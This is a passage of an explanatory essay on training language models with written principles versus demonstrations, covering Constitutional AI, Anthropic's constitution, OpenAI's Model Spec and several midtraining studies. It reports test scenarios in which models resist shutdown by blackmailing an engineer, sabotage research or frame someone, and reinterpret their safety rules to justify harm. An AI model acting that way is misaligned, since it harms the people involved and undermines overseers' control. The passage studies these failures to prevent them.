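One side experiment did use examples containing information from outside the model. Nine models tried to recognize the work of 12 humor writers, using either six pieces by the writer and six by others or a written description of the writer's voice. In the larger models, accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher with the examples, less than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain. But another model had written each description after reading the writer's work, so the knowledge in it had already been put into words. A fairer test for expert judgment would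 collect several hundred verdicts from a person, fine-tune one model on them, and give another model that person's own written definition. It would then compare both models' verdicts with the person's on new cases.

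## Training language models on principles and on demonstrations

In the tests by Spangher and colleagues, a model saw only a written rule or a few dozen examples in its prompt. Companies that build chatbots can train a model on millions of words of principles or demonstrations.

### How principles become training data

In 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced one way to train a language model on principles. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer using a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers, which served as demonstrations. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fit one of the principles. These choices became preference data that replaced the human judgments of harmlessness Anthropic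 had used before, though people still judged helpfulness.

A year later, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues tested how detailed the list had to be. They found that a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", was enough to make the largest models harmless in conversation and stop them from expressing a desire for power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. Such a short instruction, like the nurse's principle about lasting harm, depends on the reader already knowing a great deal.

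### Two published specifications

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's older constitution was basically a list of principles. The newer *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is mostly about priorities and the reasons for them. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional who can be trusted to use judgment instead of "following rigid checklists". A few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make bioweapons, apply in all circumstances, and Anthropic tries to explain those too. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that the document also contains worked examples and a ranking of priorities. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and rank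 responses.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a mixture of four kinds of guidance:

- **Hard rules** are ones that users and developers can't override. For example, the model must refuse to help make a bomb.
- **Defaults** apply until somebody asks for something else. The model normally avoids insults, but it can insult a user who asks to be roasted.
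- **Decision rubrics** are considerations to weigh in gray areas, such as whether the model could undo an action. Unlike HealthBench's rubric criteria, they carry no points.
- **Worked examples** usually pair a good response with a bad one. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the good response provides it, while the bad one first raises ethical questions about starting such a company.

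OpenAI uses few examples and chooses ones near the line between right and wrong. These should be unusually informative, for the same reason that it helps to see two labeled messages that differ in only one respect.

The two companies also give different arguments. Anthropic wants Claude to act well in situations that no rule anticipated. OpenAI argues that explicit rules make a model more predictable, give the public something definite to debate, and help because a model rarely knows a user's full situation. It concedes that better models need fewer rules. For example, the Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't show which form a model learns from best.

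### Rules that conflict

A long list of rules can also contradict itself. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules. Each rule has one of five authority levels, and higher levels override lower ones, so the researchers looked only for conflicts within a level. They grouped rules about similar behavior and had Claude Opus 5 examine each group. To report a conflict, Claude had to describe a concrete situation in which no response could satisfy both rules and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

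Claude reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers accepted five of them. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and another program will process the output automatically. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In a second, a user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. The model is supposed to state clearly that slavery is wrong, but also to help with creative work without imposing a view.

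At least one of the five is less convincing. A user describes putting their child at risk and writes "Tell me I'm not a bad mom". One rule *permits* polite reassurance and the other forbids flattery, so a response that offers no reassurance breaks neither.

Requiring Claude to describe a concrete situation and rule out other explanations made a large difference. Without this requirement, Claude reported 221 conflicts in the same groups of rules, and the reviewers accepted only three. When it had the whole document, again without the requirement, it found no real conflicts. In most of the false reports, Claude had overlooked an exception, a worked example or the order of authority. Besides illustrating the rules, the worked examples evidently settle what the rules mean when two of them seem to conflict.

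An earlier method, which Xie and colleagues summarize, looks for situations where different models disagree. But models can disagree because of their training, and the method misses a conflict if they all resolve it the same way.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic compared forms of training because its models had failed tests set in fictional scenarios. In these tests, a model working as an agent could protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical. For example, it might learn that an engineer is about to shut it down and find evidence of the engineer's affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

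Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model took the unethical option in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
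|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Demonstrations of good conduct in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Demonstrations that also gave reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of demonstrations with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 demonstrations in which the assistant always passed up an unethical option much like those in the tests. Training on them still removed less than a third of the misaligned actions. For the second set, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions before the model responded, then deleted them from the training data. The best instructions told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. In this set, the assistant still passed up the unethical option but was more likely to discuss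 its ethical obligations.

The first set may have taught so little because demonstrations don't show which options were rejected, just as residents watching a surgeon can't see the options the surgeon rejected. If an assistant simply does its work, a demonstration doesn't show whether it rejected the idea of sabotage or never noticed the opportunity. Adding reasons to the demonstration reveals the rejected option, much as a CTA interviewer does by asking about alternatives.

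But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the added instructions could also have improved the assistant's actions. In one published example, the assistant plans to document an unfair situation openly and raise it through proper channels, which is better conduct than merely avoiding sabotage. A cleaner test would keep the actions identical and delete the explanations from half of the demonstrations.

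### How Anthropic made the advice set

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a set of conversations in which the *user* faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude advises them. This took six steps:

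1. Divide the constitution into short sections.
2. For each section, generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Have Claude answer, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

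In the tests, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of demonstrations with reasons. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either size of the dataset that resembled the tests.

Step 6 mattered most. Without step 4, the rate of misaligned actions was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure's rate. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. So advice about dilemmas did little by itself, and almost all of the benefit depended on rewriting the answers with the principles at hand. This rewriting closely resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI. The rewriting might have improved the reasons, the advice or both, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

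Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though neither targeted the test scenarios. In another experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was itself meant to make the model harmless.

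### The same demonstrations, two different values

*Midtraining* is an extra training stage between the initial training on general text and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a model its principles before training it on demonstrations. They had a language model write a large, varied collection of documents discussing a specification, then trained the new model on them.

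In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. As with the two solid triangles in the collecting game, the examples fitted more than one rule, and the documents made one of the rules more plausible in advance.

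There is a simpler explanation, which is that reading about affordability makes a model favor cheap things whether or not it ever trains on cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by repeating the experiment on six models, with and without each kind of training. If T is how often a model expresses the value, the extra effect of combining documents with cheese conversations is

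T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model prefers the cheaper option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with documents only, 55% with cheese only and 75% with both. The combination then adds 75 − 55 − 60 + 50 = 10 percentage points beyond the two separate effects. These are the results in percentage points, with an asterisk for clearly significant ones:

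| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | 16.0* |
| Gemma | 11.5* | 4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | 9.2* |
| Qwen | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9* | 1.0 |
| Granite | 8.4* | 6.2* |

The combination clearly helped in 6 of the 12 cases, and only Granite showed a clear effect for both values. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version only once, so the individual figures are uncertain. Still, documents don't seem to reliably determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

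### Fewer demonstrations for the same result

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on scenarios like the ones Anthropic had used. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The demonstrations were ordinary one-question conversations, very unlike the tests. This table gives the rates of misaligned actions for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

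| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that included reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then the demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

This result has held up much better than the cheese experiment. When Baines and colleagues retrained both models with the full method, they measured rates of 6% and 11%. However, the test departed from the intended order of training. One of the researchers explained in a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the two Qwen models had been trained to act as assistants before they were trained on the documents.

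The advantage of midtraining depends on how many demonstrations are available. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included reasoning. But with 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining, and it took almost no misaligned actions either way.

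Jacobsen's rules for soybean diseases gave a learning program a similar advantage, which disappeared once the program had about 150 diagnosed plants to learn from. Written knowledge seems to be most valuable when examples are scarce. We can't tell from the Qwen3 comparison whether midtraining stops helping altogether, because both versions were nearly perfect on the test, which could hide a remaining difference.

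### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues next compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one divided the rules into many subrules. The last two were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both longer versions reduced misaligned actions compared with the bare rules. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

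| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Giving the reason for a rule makes this kind of misuse harder because the reader knows what the rule is for. If the nurse's rule covers pain "in the last six weeks" after surgery, a literal reader might ignore a patient who is one day past the limit. A reader who knows the rule is about blood clots would probably call the patient, whereas subrules help only when their writer has thought of the case.

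Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such benefit. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one justified the other rules by appeal to American interests. When asked about their choices, the models trained on the last two gave the reasons they had learned. But after further training that rewarded breaking the rules, the three models were about equally harmful and argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often. They also scored similarly on other tests of misalignment and honesty.

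The quality of the reasons may account for the different results. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That might motivate a model to follow the rule, but it gives little help in deciding what counts as harm. Li and colleagues, by contrast, explained the thinking behind each rule. The studies also used different models, training and tests, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution. The evidence so far supports giving reasons that help a reader interpret the rule, but it doesn't support the idea that any reason is enough.

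### OpenAI's negative results and the Gemini replication

Two months before *Model Spec Midtraining* appeared, OpenAI reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that a related method had little effect. The experiment used three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, and texts from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how training on text about AI affects a model's behavior. OpenAI trained one copy on about 230,000 news articles, stories and other texts in which an AI faced a choice and behaved well, another on texts in which the AI behaved badly, and the third on neither. It then trained all three on math, coding and other reasoning tasks.

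On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copies ranked as expected. But in most of the chat tests, the copy trained on text about good behavior did no better than the copy trained on text about bad behavior. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

Google DeepMind got better results when its researchers adapted Li and Kutasov's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents that describe Gemini as having those traits (midtraining), and then trained it on demonstrations. They tested it in unfamiliar situations, such as playing a therapist to a client with delusions. Demonstrations improved behavior on all four tests. Midtraining improved it on most, often adding to the benefit of the demonstrations.

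| Study | What the documents described | Training that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own principles and the reasons for them | Demonstrations of the same principles |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs making good or bad choices | Math, coding and reasoning, without safety demonstrations |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing the desired traits | Demonstrations of the same traits |

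The lack of matching demonstrations is probably the most important difference. Li and colleagues also found that training on documents alone gave far worse results than training on documents and demonstrations together. Later training can also erase what a model learned from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. But OpenAI also used a different model, documents and tests, so its experiment can't show which difference mattered.

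Before their replication succeeded, Google DeepMind's researchers spent weeks on midtraining without positive results, and the model often lost other abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when to make exceptions, although the researchers didn't test whether this was why it worked.

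The demonstrations also had faults. The researchers gave a model many examples of asking for clarification when a request was vague. It then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but the set contained too few cases in which the model should simply answer. The weakest participants at the Snorkel workshop made a similar mistake when they wrote too few functions that assigned negative labels.

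Demonstrations also passed on habits of style. Many of the Gemini examples began by validating the user's feelings, and the model learned to do the same. When the researchers removed those examples, the share of responses that began this way fell from 26% to 20%. The model did not become less likely to go along with a client's delusions, so the opening was apparently just a habit, like the nurse's preference for phoning.

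### When a few demonstrations contradict the principles

An expert's demonstrations don't always match their stated principles. To test what a model learns when the two differ, Baines and colleagues invented a shipping company whose dispatcher assigns crews to trading trips. Under the company's charter, qualified crews that have had fewer trips this year go first, regardless of cost. A dispatcher who cares only about profit picks the cheapest crew.

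One copy of a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the documents determined how the models generalized from ambiguous demonstrations, more reliably than in the cheese experiment.

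The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In conversation, the first copy could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, much as an expert can be wrong about the rules behind their own skill.

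This is less irrational than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 8,028 demonstrations fitted both motives equally well and gave the model no reason to prefer either. All the demonstrations that could distinguish the two motives supported the same one. So when someone elicits knowledge from an expert, the cases where two plausible principles conflict need the most careful checking, because a few careless decisions there could outweigh a long written explanation.

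Midtraining on documents offers some protection. In the self-preservation test on Qwen2.5, Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the good demonstrations with bad ones. Misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% in the model without it.

Another experiment tested whether a model could learn a rule from documents alone. The charter had seven clauses, and the demonstrations covered only five. The models learned those five fully even without documents about the charter. On the other two, documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the improvement came from the examples rather than the principles.

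### Who wrote the principles and the demonstrations

Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of the constitution, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models, and dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of the Model Spec. In the training experiments, language models wrote the demonstrations, usually after being given the principles. These studies therefore test how well models learn from principles and from demonstrations, but not how fully experts express their knowledge in either form.

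This matters most for interpreting the poor results of plain demonstrations. An expert's own reply can include things the expert's rules leave out, such as the nurse's warning about breathlessness. A model that writes the reply from the nurse's principle can add only what it already knows. The fall from 22% to 15% may therefore greatly underestimate what a model could learn from an expert's own work.

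The tests also required very little expertise. Before the extra training, one model reasoned that using the engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and did it anyway. The training had to make it act on a judgment it could already make. By contrast, a model trained on the nurse's decisions at a clinic must first learn which sore calves are dangerous.
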